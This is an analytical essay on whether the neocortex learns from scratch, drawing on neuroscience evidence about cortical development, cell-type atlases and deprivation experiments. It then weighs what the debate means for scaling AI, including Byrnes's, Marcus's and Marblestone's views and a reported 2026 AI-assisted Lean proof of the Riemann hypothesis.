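If the cortex is useless until it learns, other structures must run whatever a newborn does well. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They think researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. Byrnes is wary of newborn studies in general. Babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so a newborn who does so at an adult with their tongue out may not be imitating them, though two respected books present this imitation as fact. A baby's age also matters, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

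The evidence on movement fits Byrnes's view, but it also fits a cortex with inborn circuits that mature late. Traits can appear long after birth without being learned, as teeth and beards do. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to examine cortical tissue before it has had anything to learn from.

As an example, the commenter cited animals whose eyelids were sewn shut before they had seen anything. Their visual cortex still has neurons tuned to edges at particular angles, and the inputs from the two eyes have already separated. Byrnes asked whether this is true even without retinal waves, bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes open. He had already allowed in his essay that learning may begin in the womb, with such waves serving as "fake sensory data". The commenter's answer partly supported this idea. Blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as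 badly as being born without eyes. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less coordinated have disturbed responses in visual cortex and fail to follow moving stripes.

Other findings are less favourable to Byrnes. Sharma and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which ocular dominance columns, the alternating bands of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, developed even though the retina had sent no input from an early stage. This suggests that those columns, at least, are not learned from retinal input. Byrnes could reply that spontaneous activity elsewhere in the brain trained them, but the more sources of training he allows, the harder it is to identify a time before learning begins. The commenter asked him when a brain counts as "initialised", since it grows new connections and adjusts old ones at the same time.

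Byrnes replied by asking whether code that did what the neocortex does, for the same reasons, might look like a learning algorithm that starts with nothing learned. The commenter found that conceivable, but doubted that the brain itself starts from random connections. Byrnes could also argue more narrowly that neurons tuned to edges before the eyes open may not count as useful output by his definition, because they do not yet help the animal do anything. He would still have to concede that a cortex whose neurons are already sorted by edge angle starts with part of its work done. It matters a good deal whether the genome specified that tuning directly or arranged the waves of activity that produced it.

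### What a count of cell types can show

In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort its cells by which genes are active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) summarises the results. The atlases contain thousands of types of neuron, with the greatest variety in the brainstem (including the midbrain), hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, although most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. Areas of the cortex largely share the same types, with modest local variations, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Twenty years before the atlases, the retina specialist Richard Masland had guessed that the cortex alone might have a thousand types.

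Chen and Macosko explain the pattern as Byrnes would. They argue that a learning system grows by copying a few kinds of part, while a system of reflexes and drives needs special parts for each job. They describe the differences among cortical areas as adjustments to hyperparameters and architecture. However, they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for his. The atlases are independent of him, and they provide the comparison that his Area #147 criterion needs. The cell types in one cortical area are a fairly good guide to those in another, but a poor guide to those in the hypothalamus.

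They are also modest evidence against the FAQ's suggestion that cells of the same shape might follow different wiring rules because they carry different molecular tags. An atlas based on gene activity might detect such tags, but it could easily miss tags that cells carry only during brain development, or tags that differ by a few genes among cells the atlas groups as one type.

A list of cell types doesn't show how the cells connect, or whether those connections came from learning or from the genome. Two circuits built from the same cell types can do different things. The number of types also depends on how finely the researchers divide the cells. The data also come from mice, whereas Marcus and colleagues cite studies that found distinctive patterns of gene activity in the human frontal lobe, where they would expect a recent addition to the cortex's repertoire.

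### Cortex without its usual input

Some differences between adult cortical areas may result from the input they receive. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, mapped cell types across the mouse cortex and found that in mice that lose both eyes at birth, the mix of cell types in visual areas shifts towards that of neighbouring areas. *Tissueformer* measured the change by training a machine-learning model to recognise cortical areas in normal mice and then applying it to four mice without eyes. The region it identified as primary visual cortex averaged 7.1 square millimetres, compared with 9.0 in their littermates.

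Connections change as well. *The effects of lifelong blindness on murine neuroanatomy and gene expression* traced connections in mice that had lost their eyes at birth and lived to 18 months. Cells connected to the touch area had spread into tissue that normally belongs to vision, while ordinary mice had a clear border between the two. These results weaken the argument from measured differences, since two adult areas may differ because they received different signals. They also limit Byrnes's case, because the blind mice kept nearly four-fifths of the area that the model identified as primary visual cortex. That area received no signals from the eyes after birth, so much of its cellular identity must come from elsewhere.

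Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that cortex ever reorganises, in the sense of taking on a new kind of computation. They argue that studies that seem to show reorganisation have usually found weak inputs growing stronger. When kittens grow up with one eye closed, neurons in visual cortex come to respond almost entirely to the open eye, but most of those neurons would normally have responded to both eyes. In blind people, touch and sound mostly activate higher visual areas, which may handle several senses in sighted people too.

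In one respect this supports a theory of all-purpose cortex, although it looks like evidence against one. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by proposing that auditory cortex already performed a general computation that also works on visual signals. Byrnes would say the same. If all areas run one algorithm, an area that gets new input doesn't need a new computation, so he should expect no reorganisation in Makin and Krakauer's sense.

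Brain damage around birth is harder for Byrnes to explain. He cites the full recovery infants sometimes make as a sign that general intelligence can do without some of the cortex's detailed layout. But Makin and Krakauer report that recovery from a stroke at that age is often poor, and that most patients have lifelong disabilities. Some children who lose the language areas on the left do go on to speak normally. In those children, the matching areas on the right take over, and these areas already process some language in people without brain damage. Byrnes can explain this with his innate wiring diagram, since the matching areas have similar connections and so receive the right signals. But if the rest of the cortex runs the same algorithm and still cannot take over language, those connections must matter much more than he allowed in 2020.

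## What the dispute implies for building general intelligence by scaling

The 2020 post doesn't argue for scaling, the strategy of improving an AI system by giving a learning method more computation, data and parameters. Byrnes mentions the Transformer only once, to say that Gamalon's composable generative models are "way more similar to the neocortex". He believed that the cortex was uniform and that most of the AI industry was building something else. In a forum comment that year, he admitted that the algorithms most like the cortex were a backwater of machine learning, with almost no leading results on popular benchmarks. He still predicted that general intelligence would come from them, although their standing in the field made this an awkward prediction.

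Other people did connect uniformity with scaling. If one algorithm gives people sight, grammar and planning, general intelligence may need only one good learner and enough computation. If the cortex instead relies on many specialized circuits, engineers may have to design a counterpart for each. One reader of Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* wrote that the post had first moved them towards thinking that a single simple architecture could become artificial general intelligence (AGI) if scaled up far enough.

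Zhu mostly argued in the other direction, from AI to the brain. He was surprised that one general method, training neural networks on large amounts of data, could match or beat people at classifying images, synthesising speech and playing Go. He took this as evidence that general learning algorithms exist, which made it more likely that the cortex has one. He also guessed that experts' forecasts for human-level AI differ largely because they disagree about how closely a network's "intuition" resembles a person's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted since 2009 that it would arrive in the 2020s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to take more than a century, and Marcus expected 20 to 50 years.

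Combining the two arguments risks counting the same evidence twice. If we believe the cortex is uniform because deep learning has succeeded, that belief gives us no further reason to expect deep learning to succeed. Only evidence from brains, such as the experiments on rewired ferrets, can make cortical uniformity an additional reason.

Even good evidence from brains could show only that some learning algorithm scales up to human intelligence, not that today's algorithm does. Byrnes explained why in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), an essay he now tells readers not to take as his current opinion. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued that general methods that exploit computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Byrnes agreed, but pointed out that not every general method that exploits computation will succeed. A plain network that passes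 signals from each layer to the next is such a method, but no amount of computation will make it do what a Transformer does.

### Why Byrnes doubts today's models

In the same essay, Byrnes suspected, with "very low confidence", that Transformers have three weaknesses. He thought they would need far more examples than people do to form a new concept. A physicist can read one good explanation of quantum capacitance and start using the idea, but Byrnes doubted that a language model could learn it permanently from one explanation, let alone invent it. He also thought that the fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, would limit how long a model could search for an answer, whereas a person can stare at a picture until they find the camouflaged animal. He was least certain of the third weakness, that a Transformer imitating a different kind of processing would fail in strange ways on unfamiliar inputs.

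The worry about layers has held up least well, because models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each new word gives the network another pass at the problem. The worry about new concepts is now central to Byrnes's view. He imagines a developer training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because its parameters stay fixed while it reads, whereas a student's brain changes over weeks of study. Critics reply that a model could write itself better and better explanations as it goes. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it.

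In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better than people at working things out in essentially every field. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which produces impressive skills quickly but is naturally limited to what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a model trained without any grammatical language would not.

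He also asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Some people manage this, so some algorithm can, but he writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that current models fall "wildly, comically short" of it.

Byrnes expects that algorithm to come from a method that works like the brain. He calls the cortex an existence proof. It has about 100 million repeating units, and none of the dozens of theories about what its layers do has produced a simulation with modern practical uses. He guesses that once researchers find the method, one gaming graphics card could train it to human level. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He expects this in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could happen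 earlier or later.

The existence proof supports the claim that such an algorithm is possible, but it supports the estimate of 30 person-years much more weakly, because a simple idea can take a lot of work to exploit. One critic on the forum pointed out that a 30-page guide could also convey the core of a modern language model, yet those models took enormous effort to develop.

Byrnes's argument that people could find the algorithm at all is better. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he argues that a learning algorithm is much easier to reverse-engineer than the things it learns. A trained image classifier contains a vast number of intricate detectors that no engineer designed, but the procedure that produced them is comparatively short. He adds that the brain's algorithm must rely on very broad regularities, such as "things are often composed of other things", because people used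 it to invent quantum mechanics, which nothing in their evolutionary past had prepared them for.

Byrnes's argument doesn't require the cortex to use only one learning algorithm, but it does require the number to be small, so he is only partly right that none of this depends on cortical uniformity. If the cortex had 50,000 different algorithms, working them all out would be a huge job, even if each were simple. Working out ten would take longer than working out one, but it would still be far easier than copying an adult brain.

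### Built-in machinery

Marcus drew a different engineering lesson from the brain, that designers should build more in. His 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* discussed the DeepMind programs that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against themselves. DeepMind had described them as starting from a blank slate, but Marcus replied that the designers had supplied a good deal, including tree search, a procedure for exploring possible sequences of moves. Byrnes also observed in 2020 that AlphaZero used tree search because engineers had programmed it, not because the network had discovered it during training.

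Zhu quotes AlphaGo Zero's ratings on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results: 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 200,000. But 3,055 is close to the 3,144 of the earlier version that had beaten the European champion 5–0. Training alone therefore produced a very strong player, and a built-in search procedure made it much stronger. This is good evidence that some built-in machinery helps. It supports the 2014 catalogue less strongly, because tree search is one general procedure, and DeepMind used the same one for several games.

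Marcus now argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he says that leading products already contain symbolic parts. That is a fair description of a chatbot that does a calculation by writing and running a short program, since an ordinary computer language handles the step that has to be exact. But it doesn't show that the network needed built-in symbolic operations, because the network wrote the program, and people use calculators too. The small Transformer that learned variable binding without a built-in operation for it also counts against the claim that networks need such operations.

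### Rewards instead of circuits

Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 article, now places much of evolution's contribution outside the cortex and draws heavily on Byrnes. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel his "personal hunch" that AI researchers have neglected loss functions, the formulas that score a system's output during training. Language models learn mostly from a simple one that rewards predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many complicated ones, for different parts of the brain and different stages of development. The cortex itself might be a very general prediction engine, in which any area can learn to predict some of its inputs from the rest.

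Its training signals would come largely from Byrnes's steering subsystem, which must therefore respond to concepts that the genome doesn't encode. For example, people feel shame about mistakes in front of colleagues, but the genome doesn't specify what a colleague is. Byrnes explains such reactions with learned circuits he calls thought assessors, which Marblestone illustrates with a spider. The brainstem has its own crude visual system, which might detect something small and dark moving quickly towards the body and trigger a flinch. A thought assessor receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict that flinch a moment before it happens. The cortex's "spider" neurons help predict the flinch, so their connections to the assessor get stronger. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same neurons and trigger the same reaction.

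An essay in Asterisk gives some evidence for training signals of this kind. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song of an older tutor, and the error signals weaken when it sings to a mate. The reward depends on a memory the bird had to learn. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which feed separate compartments of the brain's learning centre. These findings make it plausible that brains use many training signals, but they don't show that thought assessors exist as Byrnes describes them.

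Marblestone and Byrnes agree on most of the anatomy but disagree about what AI lacks. Byrnes calls the cortex's learning algorithm "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence", while Marblestone suspects the rewards are the neglected part. If Marblestone is right, developers might get much more from existing networks by training them on better signals. Byrnes thinks they would need a different learning algorithm as well. He studies rewards mainly because they would determine a brain-like AI's goals.

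Marblestone remains unsure about variable binding. He told Patel that he doesn't know whether the brain has machinery for copying a variable from one register to another regardless of its content, or whether something close to that emerges from training. He suspects the brain is "probably" not very symbolic. This shifts his emphasis, but he has not taken back the 2014 proposal.

### What the results of 2026 change

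Developers have trained Transformers to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. Byrnes cites this range to show that one learning algorithm can do very different jobs. The evidence weakens the old nativist intuition that different skills need different designs, but it also poses a problem for Byrnes, because he thinks this algorithm is the wrong one.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis'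 Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Of the three, Byrnes has the most difficulty reconciling his views with recent events. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compared language models, as research tools, to Google and programming libraries, and predicted that they would never become autonomous researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open, to show that a problem can resist everyone for decades and yet have a solution that looks elegant in hindsight. A language model has since helped to solve it, with a proof that would fill more than 250,000 pages.

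Byrnes could answer that Alpöge guided the work for months. He could also cite Torres's report that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Perhaps Claude combined existing concepts without inventing any. But if existing human knowledge is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a system limited to that knowledge can do much more than Byrnes made it sound. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt, also weaken the point about guidance.

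Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. He is right that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, but it shows that systems built around a Transformer can go much further than most people expected in abstract reasoning, which Marcus has long considered their weak point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a week earlier forecasters expected a proof in 2035.

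Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. These methods suit formal proofs, which a computer can check, but are a poor fit for Byrnes's example of founding a company, where the result takes years to arrive. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of how well AI will do at that kind of task.

### Who can claim the proof checker

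Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus favours. It applies fixed rules to exact symbols and does not learn. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad says companies are recognising that the key to general intelligence is combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. On this reading, the Riemann proof is a success for neurosymbolic AI, because the network supplied ideas and a symbolic program checked that they were correct.

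Supporters of scaling can reply that Lean had existed for years without producing such a proof. A trained network guided by a mathematician found this one, and it could write in Lean's symbols without having Lean's rules built in.

Marblestone's view suggests that Lean supplies the training signal in this work, as the steering subsystem does in his account of the brain, though Lean is far simpler. He had told Patel that Lean's results make an ideal training reward because a proof either passes or fails, and he expected the approach to keep working. He said that "maybe" it would lead to a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

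Which description fits depends on when Lean was used. If it only certified the finished proof, its role was like a referee's, and having a referee does not make a mathematician a hybrid system. If it was also used to correct drafts along the way, Marcus has a stronger case, since a network working alone might never have kept 17 million lines free of error. If the network was trained beforehand on Lean's verdicts, the symbolic part helped to produce the skill, but the network may no longer need it for every step.
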